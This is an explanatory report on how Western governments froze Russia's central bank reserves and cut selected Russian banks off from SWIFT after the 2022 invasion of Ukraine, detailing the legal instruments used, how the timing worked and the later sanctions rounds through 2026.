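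The Financial Times and Fishman report that the call worked, but not what Draghi said. One good answer to Yellen's worry would have been that joint action left countries few good alternatives for holding large reserves. If the United States had acted alone, a nervous central bank could have swapped its dollars for euros, as Russia had done. But if the issuers of euros, pounds and yen joined in, those currencies would be no safer than the dollar. Draghi was in a strong position to make this case because he had spent eight years in charge of the euro, which now faced the same risk. Joint action would not have removed the danger, since a central bank could still buy gold or yuan.

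The coalition announced the measures at 5 p.m. in Washington, which was 7 a.m. on Sunday in Tokyo. Biden had approved the package only minutes earlier. Japan's prime minister was the only G7 leader who had not signed. A Biden official told Wallace-Wells that Tokyo had "the disadvantage of this happening overnight". Japan joined soon afterwards, so the delay did little harm. But Russia held about 9% of its reserves in Japan, as bonds and deposits, and the rest of the coalition had gone ahead without a firm commitment from the government that could freeze those assets.

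### Why nobody blocked it

EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member states, so any one of them could have blocked the EU's part of the freeze. Germany and Italy were the most likely to object. In Washington, the decision was Biden's, but he would have found it hard to start a financial conflict this large over the objections of a Treasury secretary who had once run the Federal Reserve. Britain, Canada and Japan could not have vetoed the plan, but if they had stayed out, Russia could still have sold assets there.

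The participants mostly attribute the quick agreement to public shock. Officials told Boak that images of bombing and death led the Europeans to agree to the freeze almost at once. A Biden official told Wallace-Wells that European politics "did a one-eighty", from worrying about costs to wanting to hit Russia hard. Shock explains the timing, since on Tuesday Scholz was resisting measures that Germany accepted on Saturday. It also made a veto embarrassing, because a leader who blocked the package would have had to defend that to voters who had just watched Russia shell Kyiv.

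The speech and the pictures do not explain which measures the leaders chose, because the same leaders who froze the reserves removed only selected banks from SWIFT and left oil and gas exports alone. They were willing to go further with measures that posed less of a threat to Europe's energy supply. The New York Times lists the interests that usually slow down EU sanctions: Russian tourists on Greek islands and Cypriot beaches, Italian and French luxury goods, diamonds in Antwerp, and Austrian banks with branches in Russia. The freeze did not directly take customers away from any of these industries. Its main risk to the coalition was a loss of trust in Western currencies, which would come later and be spread across whole economies, so no industry had much reason to lobby against it. The freeze was mainly a matter for finance ministries and central banks, and the most serious known objection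 came from one of them.

Personal trust mainly made agreement faster. Singh's European counterparts had promised to follow if Washington went first, and after months of weekly or daily calls, Singh could believe them. Yellen could take Draghi's word on a technical question without waiting for a committee. Without their phone call, Biden would probably still have got an agreement, but perhaps not before Monday, when Russia was expected to start moving its money in earnest. Draghi, Italy's prime minister, was also one of the freeze's main advocates. Italy's parliament had many former admirers of Putin, and The Irish Times thought that in other circumstances the country could have been a serious problem for EU unity.

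Officials tended to credit their own side. Canadian sources told Reuters about Freeland's part, EU officials told the Financial Times about Draghi's, and the White House spoke of months of American-led planning. All of these accounts may be largely true. That week Freeland, Draghi, Baerbock and Singh were all arguing for action against the central bank, but each government needed to know that the others would act too.

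### What the leaders promised

The European Commission's *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022) fits on little more than a page. The leaders of the Commission, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States committed themselves to five things:

- removing selected Russian banks from SWIFT
- preventing the central bank from using its reserves "in ways that undermine the impact of our sanctions"
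- acting against people who helped the war effort, including by limiting the sale of "golden passports" to wealthy Russians
- launching a transatlantic task force in the coming week to find and freeze the assets of sanctioned people and companies
- coordinating more closely against disinformation and other hybrid warfare

On 26 February the signatories only promised to impose measures "within the coming days", although Wallace-Wells writes that they "prohibited" dealings with the central bank that day. Canada, for example, still had to issue its own ban, which it announced in *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions* (Government of Canada, 2022). The wording on the reserves also allowed for less than a complete freeze, because it covered only uses that would weaken the sanctions.

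On a White House call that evening, reporters asked whether the United States would put the central bank on its main sanctions list, which would block all its American assets. The official said the administration was "still finalizing the specific execution modality". The measure might restrict the bank's transactions, its existing assets or both. When reporters asked how much of the $630 billion in reserves it would cover, the official answered "all of it", arguing that Russia needed Western banks to use its reserves to support the rouble. That was an exaggeration, because the coalition did not control the gold in Moscow or the yuan claims in China.

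The list of banks to be removed from SWIFT was also unfinished. Officials did not yet know whether the network could separate energy payments from others. If it could, they might exempt those payments, and if not, they planned to keep the banks that handled most of them connected.

The leaders also did not say what Russia would have to do to get its reserves back. A source involved told Wallace-Wells that the diplomats had hardly discussed it, and the Financial Times reported in April that Western governments still had no answer. Leaving this out made it easier to agree in three days, because governments that wanted to force a withdrawal and governments that wanted to weaken Russia for years could sign the same text. But they could not delay giving the freeze legal force, because on Saturday night the joint statement did not yet oblige any bank to refuse an order from Russia's central bank.

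## Turning the announcement into law before markets opened

A bank has to pay out a customer's money when the customer asks, even if political leaders have announced a freeze. Before trading resumed on Monday 28 February, the coalition therefore needed rules that made it illegal to carry out the Russian central bank's orders. It could produce them in days because no legislature had to pass a new act. The US, the EU, the UK and Canada added a few lines to their existing sanctions on Russia, and Japan used its existing foreign exchange law.

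### The American order

The United States relied on an order that President Biden had signed ten months before the invasion. Executive Order 14024, of 15 April 2021, declared a national emergency over Russia's conduct under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign governments and companies. Most of the grounds listed in the order, as published in the Federal Register, concern election interference, cyberattacks, corruption and the targeting of dissidents abroad, but the last includes violations of other states' territorial integrity, so the order already covered an invasion. After consulting the State Department, the director of OFAC could issue "directives" under the order, each banning particular kinds of dealing.

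OFAC had already used this power against the central bank. Since June 2021, it had barred American financial institutions from lending to the bank or buying newly issued bonds from it. On 22 February 2022, OFAC extended the ban to secondary-market trading in bonds issued after 1 March. Both rules also covered Russia's finance ministry and its National Wealth Fund, which holds the state's savings from oil and gas. Directive 4, issued on 28 February, went beyond loans and bonds and forbade US persons to take part in "any transaction involving" the same three bodies, including transferring assets to them or exchanging currency for them. It also forbade evasion, and an official on the White House call that morning said Russia could not use other banks or companies as its agents.

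The fund belonged on the list because its money overlapped with the reserves. About 60% of the fund, or $115 billion, was in accounts at the central bank and counted towards the reserves, according to *The West strikes a blow at the Russian economy*, an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. If the directive had named only the central bank, Russia could have tried to argue that some of the frozen money belonged to its finance ministry.

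Two directives that OFAC issued on 24 February against Sberbank and other large Russian companies did not take effect until 26 March. A month's notice lets banks close accounts and settle trades in an orderly way. The same notice would have let Russia's central bank empty its accounts, so Directive 4 took effect immediately. OFAC issued it on its website and did not publish it in the Federal Register until the end of May.

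OFAC issued General License 8A with the directive. A general licence is a standing permission for a class of transactions that would otherwise be illegal. OFAC already had one for energy payments involving the sanctioned banks, and 8A extended it to the central bank. The permission ran until 24 June 2022, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *US Expands Sanctions to Include Russia's Central Bank and Direct Investment Fund* (2022). Officials said they wanted to avoid a jump in energy prices that would have enriched Putin. They also expected banks to need time to separate energy payments from other payments, and they saw the resulting disruption as further harm to Russia.

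Officials described the directive as broader than its text. One told reporters that it prohibited dollar transactions with the central bank "by anyone", including foreign banks and international institutions. But the directive binds only US persons, and the US Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022) mentions only assets held in the United States or by US persons elsewhere.

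The American directive also blocked many dollar payments between foreign banks. A German bank that wanted to send the Russian central bank's dollars to a bank in Dubai would usually need an American bank to pass them on, and the American bank now had to refuse. The German bank also took a legal risk by asking, because the directive forbids transactions that cause someone else to violate it. But a bank outside the coalition could still have moved dollars between two of its own customers on its own books. At the start of 2022, at least $28 billion of Russia's dollars were claims on institutions outside the United States, and Washington needed the other governments' laws to be sure of freezing them.

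### Three paragraphs in EU law

The EU adopts sanctions in two steps. The Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments vote, first takes a foreign-policy decision that commits those governments. This decision must be unanimous, so any government can veto it. The Council then applies the decision through a regulation, which needs only a qualified majority. The regulation binds every person and company in the EU directly, so Euroclear had to obey at once, without waiting for a Belgian law. Each government had a veto again whenever the measures came up for renewal.

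The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) fills three pages of the EU's Official Journal, and much of it is about closing EU airspace to Russian aircraft. It amended a regulation that the Council had adopted on 31 July 2014, two weeks after the downing of MH17. On 23 February 2022 the Council had inserted a new Article 5a into that regulation to restrict borrowing by Russia's government and central bank. Five days later it added three paragraphs to the article:

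- Paragraph 4 bans any transaction that has to do with managing the central bank's reserves or its other assets. The ban also covers dealings with anyone who acts for the bank or on its instructions.
- Paragraph 5 lets national authorities authorise a transaction that is "strictly necessary to ensure the financial stability" of the EU or of their own country.
- Paragraph 6 requires a government that intends to use this exception to inform the other member states and the Commission immediately.

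Suppose an Austrian bank had swapped a large sum of euros for dollars with the Russian central bank, with the second half of the swap due in March. If the ban stopped the exchange, the Austrian bank could be short of money it had promised to others. Paragraph 5 lets Austria allow that one payment. The other governments have no vote on it, so in theory a member state that wanted to help Russia could have abused the exception. The notice rule makes this harder to do secretly, because a government must announce that it intends to allow a transaction with the central bank, whereas it may report an exemption from the airspace ban in the same regulation up to two weeks after granting it.

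On Sunday von der Leyen had promised both to ban the central bank's transactions and to "freeze all its assets", according to FStech's *UK announces sanctions against Russia's central bank*. The three paragraphs contain only the ban, which had much the same effect on the central bank as a freeze.

The regulation took effect on 28 February, the day it was published. The US Treasury's release that morning said the EU had acted "last night", which is consistent with that date because late Sunday evening in Washington was already Monday in Brussels.

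### London, Ottawa, Tokyo and the rest

The late decision caught some allies off guard, the Financial Times reported, and officials at the British Treasury had until 7 a.m. on Monday, when London's markets opened. By then they had a press notice ready, the *UK Statement on Further Economic Sanctions Targeted at the Central Bank*, in which the government announced an "intention" to ban transactions and promised to take the necessary steps immediately. That day the Cyprus Mail (2022) carried a Reuters report that Britain had banned them. A day later, the law firm DLA Piper (2022) was still describing what the measures were "likely" to prohibit.

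The paperwork shows how rushed UK ministers were. They made *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2022* (2022) at 8.10 p.m. on Monday and laid it before Parliament at 11 p.m. The ban on serving the central bank came in *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations 2022* (2022). A minister signed it at 11.30 a.m. on Tuesday, Parliament received it at 4 p.m. and it became law at 5 p.m., 34 hours after London's markets had opened on Monday morning.

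The British text is also the most detailed. It forbids providing financial services to manage the reserves or assets of the same three Russian bodies, any company they own or control, or anyone acting for them. It explicitly covers bullion and special drawing rights, a reserve asset issued by the IMF. A provider commits an offence only if it knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, whom it is serving. The Treasury can license exceptions on five grounds, including humanitarian aid, financial stability and "an extraordinary situation". This is much looser than the EU's single exception, and would be a natural precaution for officials who had not had time to think through every case.

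On Monday, Canada put the central bank on the same sanctions list as Putin. The Government of Canada's *Canada imposes additional economic measures on Russia* (2022) calls this "effectively, an asset freeze". The listing prohibits people in Canada, and Canadians abroad, from dealing with any of the bank's property or providing it with financial services. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it replaced a narrower, four-day-old ban on Russian government debt. The new rules applied from the day they were registered, before they were published, according to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2022).

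Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced on Monday that Tokyo would limit transactions with the central bank, and the government froze the assets on Tuesday 1 March. The freeze was reported on Tuesday morning in Asia, when it was still Monday evening in Washington (Malay Mail, *Japan freezes assets of Russia's central bank as part of new sanctions*, 2022). Under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, it restricts payments to the central bank and requires official permission for deposits, trusts and loans, according to White & Case's *Japan Imposes Additional Sanctions Against Russia* (2022). Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2022), a Japanese law firm, noted that the freeze on two other Russian banks would start only on 31 March, so Tokyo, like OFAC, gave ordinary banks a month's notice but gave the central bank none.

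On Monday, Switzerland gave up its earlier reluctance to join sanctions, but it began with only the packages the EU had adopted on 23 and 25 February, according to *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia* (2022), a notice from SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's secretariat. The only measure these applied to the Russian central bank was a ban on lending to it, according to the Swiss law firm Lenz & Staehelin. Switzerland banned transactions with the bank at 6 p.m. on Friday 4 March, according to SECO's *Ukraine* (2022). A later revision added the National Wealth Fund by name, according to Baker McKenzie (2022).

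Other countries joined over the next two weeks. From 8 March, South Korea banned transactions with the central bank and froze its assets in won, Rappler reported, with an exception for energy payments (National Law Review, 2022). Australia had imposed sanctions on the central bank by 18 March, when it added the finance ministry and the wealth fund, according to the Australian Government's *New sanctions on Russian banks and oligarchs* (2022). From 14 March, Singapore barred its financial institutions from lending to the central bank or helping it issue securities, according to Baker McKenzie, which would hinder new borrowing but would not freeze existing reserves.

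| Government | In force (local time) | Instrument | Effect on the central bank | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 28 February | Regulation 2022/334 | Ban on transactions managing its reserves and assets | Council of the European Union |
| United States | 28 February, morning | Directive 4 under Executive Order 14024 | Ban on all transactions by US persons | Federal Register |
| Canada | 28 February | Regulations SOR/2022-31 | Asset freeze and ban on services | Canada Gazette |
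| Japan | 1 March | Measures under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Asset freeze | Anderson Mori & Tomotsune |
| United Kingdom | 1 March, 5 p.m. | Statutory Instrument 2022/205 | Ban on services for managing reserves and assets | UK government |
| Switzerland | 4 March, 6 p.m. | Revised ordinance on Ukraine | Ban on transactions | SECO |
| South Korea | 8 March | Finance ministry measure | Ban on transactions; won assets immobilised | Rappler |
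| Singapore | 14 March | Financial measures | Ban on new lending and fundraising only | Baker McKenzie |
| Australia | By 18 March | Sanctions listing | Listed as a sanctioned entity | Australian Government |

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, a bank for central banks, did not answer to any single government, and Russia's central bank was a member. On 28 February, a reporter asked whether the BIS and the Swiss government were taking part. The American official replied that the ban also covered dollars at international institutions, but did not mention the Swiss.

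Economists could not tell whether the sanctions reached Russia's accounts at the BIS, according to a press report reposted by Regtech Africa. The National Bank of Ukraine's *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services* says that the Ukrainian central bank asked the BIS to cut Russia off. The Bank of England also raised the matter with the BIS, according to a British government answer on the website Parallel Parliament. On 10 March, ten days after Directive 4, the BIS said it had suspended the Russian central bank from all its services and meetings and would not let anyone use it to get around sanctions, as reported in Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022).

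### Why Washington chose a ban over a full block

The same day, OFAC imposed stricter sanctions on another Russian state fund, the Russian Direct Investment Fund, and its chief executive, Kirill Dmitriev. It put them on its main sanctions list, which "blocks" all their property in the United States or held by US persons. It put the central bank on a separate list for bodies under more limited restrictions.

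For a deposit in New York, Directive 4's ban on transactions has nearly the same effect as blocking. Under the ban, a US bank holding Russian central bank money cannot do anything with it, and in an official's words the assets "are stuck in that institution". But blocking covers more. It applies to any property in which the target has an interest, even if the target takes no part in the deal. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, it also automatically covers every company in which blocked owners together hold at least half the shares. White & Case pointed out that this rule does not apply to Directive 4.

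Officials gave no public reason, on the call that announced the measure, for banning dealings with the three bodies instead of blocking them, but the 50 Percent Rule may explain it. Washington had just sanctioned Russia's ten largest financial institutions in different ways, blocking some completely and only limiting the dollar payments or borrowing of others. Blocking the finance ministry would have overridden those choices by also blocking any bank or energy company in which it held a majority. OFAC could have exempted companies with licences, but it would have had to find out which ones needed them before Monday, and a ban on dealing with three named bodies avoided that research.

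Yellen's worry about the dollar may also help explain why the US banned transactions with Russia's central bank instead of putting it on OFAC's main blacklist. Central banks in places like Beijing or Riyadh might have found a ban less alarming. This is a guess about motives, and the reassurance would have been slight, because a ban could immobilize their own dollars just as firmly. Canada and Japan froze the Russian central bank's assets outright and seem to have had no special trouble, but they held far less of the reserves than the EU did.

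The lighter tool had a practical drawback. Directive 4 stopped Russia's money from moving but did not at first require American institutions to report what they held. OFAC added that requirement more than a year later, on 19 May 2023, in *Directive 4 (as Amended) Under Executive Order 14024*, and gave holders until 18 June to send in their first reports.

### The gap before Monday morning

The leaders announced the freeze at 5 p.m. on Saturday in Washington, and OFAC issued its directive at about 7.30 a.m. on Monday, more than 38 hours later. In between, Russia had been told what was coming, but American banks were not yet forbidden to help it. On Saturday evening, officials were still working out what form the measure would take. Russia's central bank spent the weekend trying to bring assets home or send them to what an official called "safe havens".

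The plan worked mostly because it was announced on a weekend. Banks can receive instructions on a Sunday, but the main markets and payment systems are closed, so a large bond sale or transfer has to wait for Monday. Some institutions may also have refused to move the assets before the law required them to. Central Banking's *Western officials call for freeze of Bank of Russia’s overseas assets* reported that, while those officials were still calling for a freeze, a spokesman for Germany's Bundesbank said any Russian central bank assets it held were already frozen. Commercial custodians also had little to gain from rushing through a transfer that their governments had promised to outlaw within hours.

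The freeze was less secure where the law came late. At the start of the year Russia had about $57 billion in claims on Japan and $31 billion on Britain. Both countries had promised a ban, but neither had one in force during business hours on Monday, and Britain had none until late on Tuesday afternoon. In the meantime, keeping those assets in place depended on banks being cautious and on American and EU rules that covered some of the same institutions.

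None of the governments appears to have published how much money escaped the freeze. The central bank's reported reserves fell from $643.2 billion on 18 February to $604.4 billion on 25 March, according to The Business Standard's *Russia's reserves have plummeted $38B since invading Ukraine*. That total still included the frozen assets, and moving a deposit from Frankfurt to Shanghai would not have changed it, so the $38.8 billion fall is not a measure of how much escaped. The central bank attributed the fall to currency sales, foreign-currency lending and changes in the value of its assets. Some of those sales were legal because they took place before the freeze.

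A better check is to compare the amount the coalition could have frozen with the amount Russia reported frozen. On 1 January, the seven coalition countries in the central bank's breakdown accounted for about $316 billion of its reserves. In March, Russia's finance ministry said the sanctions had frozen around $300 billion, according to Rappler. Rounding, exchange rates and the sales of 24 and 25 February could account for much of the $16 billion difference, which is about 5%. The comparison is rough because the breakdown classifies bonds by who issued them, not who held them. But if Russia had moved $100 billion out that weekend, the two figures should be much further apart.

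Nabiullina acknowledged that the sanctions prevented her from intervening to support the rouble on Monday, according to Air Freight News' *Central Bank sanctions halt Russia’s ruble intervention*. Any money the central bank had managed to move was therefore too little, or not in a form it could use, that day.

The leaders could have waited to announce the freeze until the legal texts were ready on Sunday night. That would have given Russia less warning, though perhaps not much less, since 27 governments had to approve the EU's text and Russia's central bank was already asking custodians about moving its assets. The public promise also made it awkward for Japan or Switzerland to stay out. Announcing on Saturday was a reasonable risk for the EU and the United States, because both had binding rules within hours of the first European markets opening. Britain and Japan took a bigger risk. If the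 leaders had agreed on a Tuesday evening, every financial centre would have opened the next morning with Russia forewarned and the legal texts unfinished.

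## Cutting selected banks off from SWIFT

The coalition took two weeks to keep its other main promise, to remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT, whereas the EU's ban on dealing with Russia's central bank took effect two days after the statement. The first removals covered seven of the roughly 300 Russian banks on the network. European companies paid for Russian oil and gas through SWIFT, so before removing a bank, governments had to find out how many of those payments it handled.

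### Who can order a removal

SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law, and its member institutions elect a board of 25 directors. The National Bank of Belgium leads its oversight, together with the other central banks of the G10, a group of eleven rich countries that includes the United States, Britain and Japan (National Bank of Belgium, 2024). A wider forum, set up in 2012, also includes the central banks of China and Russia. The overseers mainly check that the network is secure and reliable. SWIFT says that only governments and legislators can impose or lift sanctions, and that as a Belgian company it must follow EU law.

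The order therefore had to come from the EU, where any of the 27 governments could veto it. The United States, Britain and Canada had signed the joint statement, but they could only lobby. According to SWIFT, its board had no choice, because SWIFT had to disconnect any bank that an EU regulation made it illegal to serve. On the White House call of 26 February, however, an American official said that Belgian law also required a vote of SWIFT's board.

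SWIFT has acted without an EU order at least once. In November 2018 it suspended some Iranian banks, saying that the step was regrettable but justified by the stability of the wider financial system. The United States had just restored its own sanctions on Iran against the EU's wishes, so SWIFT was probably responding to American pressure. In 2022 the United States didn't need to bypass the EU, because the Commission agreed with it.

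### The Iranian precedent

American officials called their plan for Russia "the Iran model". On 15 March 2012 the Council of the European Union prohibited financial messaging companies such as SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks it had already sanctioned. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, nobody had cut banks off from SWIFT before. SWIFT (2012) announced the disconnection the same day and set it for 4 p.m. GMT on Saturday 17 March. The disconnection affected as many as 30 banks, including Iran's central bank, according to domain-b's *EU blocks payment gateway for Iran* (2012). In January 2016 the EU lifted its sanctions on many of them, and SWIFT reconnected those banks.

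The Iranian case had shown that SWIFT could disconnect dozens of banks within two days of an EU decision and readmit them later. The coalition departed from that model by leaving Russia's central bank on the network, where it could still send messages that Western institutions were no longer allowed to act on.

### Looking for the energy payments

On the 26 February call, the American official said that removals from SWIFT tended not to come with exemptions for particular products. Later in the call, the official described SWIFT as "like Gmail for banks" and said the coalition was working with it around the clock to find out whether energy payments were marked as such in its messages, so that the coalition could exempt them.

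An EU official said in a report carried by Rappler (2022) that SWIFT could not distinguish between types of payment. The EU could expel a bank or leave it connected, but could not ask SWIFT to block only some of the bank's transactions.

SWIFT's *Ukraine and Russia Geopolitical Issues and Sanctions Customer FAQs* (2022) helps explain why. The network automatically checks certain fields, such as those that can hold the code of a bank involved in the payment. But customers who want to say what a payment is for do so in a free-text field, which SWIFT does not screen. A company buying gas might write "gas, February", a contract number or nothing.

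SWIFT could have created a code for energy payments. It had changed its message formats before, for example in 2010 to show which customers were behind certain payments between banks. But banks around the world would have had to adopt the code within days, and Russian exporters would have had a strong incentive to label payments for timber or steel as payments for gas. The coalition therefore settled for removing only banks that handled little of the energy trade.

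### Choosing seven banks

EU ambassadors agreed on the list on Tuesday 1 March:

- VTB
- Bank Otkritie
- Novikombank
- Promsvyazbank
- Bank Rossiya
- Sovcombank
- VEB, the state development bank

Officials gave two public reasons for choosing these banks. The European Commission said the EU and other G7 countries had already sanctioned them. A senior EU official told reporters they were chosen for their ties to the state and, through it, to the war. Neither reason explains why the list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which the state controlled and the United States had already sanctioned. The EU official gave the real reason when asked about Sberbank and Gazprombank, a bank part-owned by the gas company Gazprom, saying that the two were the main channels for oil and gas payments.

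More than half of the member states wanted to remove those two banks as well, according to Liboreiro's *These are the 7 Russian banks banned from SWIFT* (2022). Poland was among the countries pushing for a longer list, according to Bloomberg's *EU to Ban Seven Russian Banks From SWIFT, Spare Key Firms* (2022). But the decision had to be unanimous, and some governments objected because they feared losing the gas and feared that Russia would cut off supplies in retaliation.

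The exemption covered a large part of the banking system. Sberbank had assets of 37.5 trillion roubles, twice VTB's, and held around half of the country's deposits. Gazprombank had another 7.5 trillion. A senior EU official told Liboreiro that the banks on the list, excluding VEB, made up 25% of the Russian banking system.

Niclas Poitiers, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called removing only selected banks "a half-hearted measure" and said he was not sure what purpose it served, since a customer of a removed bank could open an account at another one. This is a fair judgement of the SWIFT list alone, but Sberbank, which was not on the list, faced other measures. *Russia's war on Ukraine* (Stamegna and Boehm, 2022) reports that the European Central Bank ordered Sberbank to close its European arm, which the regulator expected to fail. The Commission estimated that all its financial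 sanctions together affected 70% to 80% of the Russian banking system.

A longer list would also have taken longer to agree. Governments that wanted Sberbank on it could have withheld their agreement, but VTB would have stayed connected to SWIFT in the meantime. They accepted the list of seven banks, and the Commission said it was ready to add more at short notice.

### What the ten days were for

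On 1 March SWIFT was still asking governments which banks they meant, Interfax (2022) reported. That day the Council of the EU adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022), which named the seven banks, and it published the regulation on 2 March. Article 5h bans "specialised financial messaging services" for these banks from 12 March, and for any company in Russia of which they own more than 50%. Because the article does not name SWIFT, the ban also stops a competitor in the EU from taking over the banks' business.

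SWIFT's staff then had to identify which network connections the ban on the seven banks covered. On 2 March they told customers that it also applied to seven Russian subsidiaries, including VTB's investment bank and an insurer's bank that belonged to Otkritie. Two days later they sent out the 16 codes that these 14 institutions used on the network. They postponed some unrelated software updates to make time for the work. On Saturday 12 March, between 10 a.m. and 11 p.m. GMT, SWIFT disconnected the 14 institutions. It deleted any messages still queued, and the banks' contracts with SWIFT ended.

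Disconnecting the banks does not seem to have required ten days. SWIFT had the full list of codes by 4 March, and in 2012 it had disconnected up to 30 Iranian banks two days after the EU's decision. The Commission said the transition period was meant to give SWIFT time and also to limit the harm to European businesses and financial markets. One large member state had asked for 30 days.

European companies probably had more business to wind up in 2022 than in 2012. The EU had sanctioned the Iranian banks before it cut them off, but the Russian list could include banks that only partner countries had sanctioned. A European company might still have been trading lawfully through one of those banks, and ten days gave it time to collect what a Russian customer owed or ask the customer to pay from another bank. European banks could use the time to complete payments already under way and then cancel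 the electronic permissions that let the Russian banks send them authenticated messages.

The Russian banks had the same ten days. They could complete foreign payments, agree with partners abroad on another way to send payment instructions, and warn customers to open accounts elsewhere. Importers with urgent bills had the strongest reason to move early, so some of the trade payments that the measure might have disrupted had probably moved away from the seven banks before 12 March.

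The delay still did less harm than the same notice would have done to the freeze, because a bank cannot move its SWIFT connection out of reach as a central bank can move its reserves. VTB lost its connection on 12 March, whatever preparations it had made.

### What a removed bank can still do

A bank removed from SWIFT keeps its accounts at other banks but can no longer use SWIFT to send them payment instructions. Suppose a VTB customer needs to pay for machine parts from Turkey, and VTB keeps dollars at a bank in Istanbul. Before 12 March, VTB would have sent that bank a SWIFT message telling it which account to debit. Afterwards, VTB would have to send the instruction by telephone, by fax or over a private connection. This is slow, and the Istanbul bank would have to check that a fax really came from VTB.

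The Istanbul bank may decide that dealing with a removed bank is not worth the trouble and legal risk. American officials were counting on this. The official on the 26 February call expected most banks to stop dealing with the removed banks.

A bank that stayed connected, such as Sberbank, could not easily forward payments openly for a removed bank such as VTB, because SWIFT rejected messages with a removed bank's code in the fields it checked. SWIFT did not search the free text for the bank's name, and left that to the banks' own sanctions filters. Regulation 2022/345 also banned people and companies under EU jurisdiction from knowingly standing in for a removed bank, but it did not bind a bank in Istanbul or Dubai.

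All seven banks were already on Western asset-freeze lists, which barred most business with them unless a regulator allowed it, according to US Trade Monitor's *EU Imposes Measure to Remove 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT Network* (2022). Where such a freeze applied, losing SWIFT made little further difference. Removal mattered more in countries such as Turkey and India, where banks used SWIFT every day but the government had not imposed sanctions.

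### Russia's own network

After the threats of 2014, the Bank of Russia built a messaging system known by its Russian initials, SPFS. Russia had a further warning in September 2021, when the European Parliament called on the EU to consider a SWIFT cut-off to deter aggression. By early 2022 SPFS had about 400 users, nearly all Russian. Even inside Russia, SWIFT carried about 70% of transfers, according to EU officials quoted by Rappler.

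SPFS could keep payments moving between Russian banks after some were removed from SWIFT. It was useful for foreign trade only if the foreign bank had also joined, and few had. China's CIPS, which handles cross-border payments in yuan, was another possible route, but in 2022 EU officials still considered it small. India also had its own messaging system.

After the removals, SPFS grew to about 550 users by late 2023. Roughly 150 of them were foreign, about three times the foreign total in April 2022. In June 2024 the EU banned its banks operating outside Russia from connecting to SPFS. That November, OFAC warned foreign banks that joining it could expose them to American sanctions, so a bank in Central Asia, for example, had to weigh its Russian business against its access to dollars.

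### Later removals, 2022 to 2026

SWIFT disconnected three banks in Belarus, Russia's ally, on 20 March 2022. It disconnected Sberbank on 14 June, under a further EU regulation (SWIFT, 2022). The same sanctions package banned most imports of Russian oil, so Europe had less reason to protect Sberbank's payments. Gazprombank was not on the June list. Europe was still buying Russian gas, and some European customers were still paying through Gazprombank in November 2024, when the United States imposed sanctions that threatened those payments.

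The EU had SWIFT disconnect more banks in March and July 2025. In July it also replaced the messaging ban with a full transaction ban, which forbids anyone under EU jurisdiction from doing business with the listed banks. This dealt with the main weakness of a SWIFT removal, at least inside the EU, because European companies could no longer pay a listed bank by another route.

In July 2026 EU ambassadors agreed to add another 32 banks to the transaction ban, according to Xinhua's *EU agrees on 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). The EU later adopted the package, according to RFE/RL's *ЕС принял 21-й пакет санкций против России за войну в Украине*. On 23 November 2026 von der Leyen proposed extending the ban to about 60 more banks and removing all of them from SWIFT, according to Anadolu's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia* (2026). That proposal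 also needs the agreement of all 27 governments.

The EU added banks in stages over more than four years, which protected its energy supplies and kept its members united. This also left Russian companies a connected bank to move to after each round, and gave them time to find routes that avoided SWIFT. The November proposal also covers cryptocurrency and payment networks, including some in third countries that the EU accuses of helping Russia evade sanctions. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports* (2026) reports that the Commission has set up a task force to pursue them.

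## How fast the coalition acted

The EU's ban on dealing with Russia's central bank took effect about four days after the invasion, and the American ban followed within hours. SWIFT disconnected the first seven banks 16 days after the invasion, and the EU kept buying Russian crude oil shipped by sea until December. Whether four days is fast depends on when the count starts and how quickly governments froze other countries' money in earlier cases.

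### The timeline in hours

All times in the table below are in UTC. In February, London is on UTC, Brussels is one hour ahead, Kyiv two and Tokyo nine, and Washington is five hours behind.

This section measures time from 03:00 UTC on Thursday 24 February. Putin's televised announcement aired just before 5 a.m. in Kyiv, and people in Kharkiv and Odesa heard explosions at around 5, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Putin declares war on Ukraine*. The Kyiv Post reports that the news agency AFP sent an alert about the speech shortly before 03:00 GMT. Some Russian troops may have moved slightly earlier. KTVZ's *Here's what we know about how Russia's invasion of Ukraine unfolded* describes webcam footage of a person in camouflage at a border crossing from Crimea at 4.08 a.m. Counting from then would add only 52 minutes to each figure.

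| Event | Local time | UTC | Hours after invasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion | 24 Feb, about 5 a.m., Kyiv | 24 Feb, 03:00 | 0 | The Kyiv Independent |
| Joint statement | 26 Feb, 5 p.m., Washington | 26 Feb, 22:00 | 67 | The Japan Times |
| EU ban in force | 28 Feb, early hours, Brussels | 27 Feb, 23:00 to 28 Feb, 05:00 | 92–98 | Peoples Gazette |
| US ban announced | 28 Feb, 7.30 a.m., Washington | 28 Feb, 12:30 | 105.5 | White House |
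| Japanese freeze | 1 March, morning, Tokyo | 28 Feb, 15:00 to 1 March, 03:00 | 108–120 | Malay Mail |
| British ban in force | 1 March, 5 p.m., London | 1 March, 17:00 | 134 | UK government |
| Swiss ban in force | 4 March, 6 p.m., Bern | 4 March, 17:00 | 206 | SECO |
| SWIFT disconnects the first banks | 12 March, 10 a.m. to 11 p.m. GMT | The same | 391–404 | SWIFT |

The time of the joint statement can be checked against *Pressure cranked up on Putin* (Parry, 2022), a report for the British channel GB News published at 22:43 that evening, 43 minutes after the announcement.

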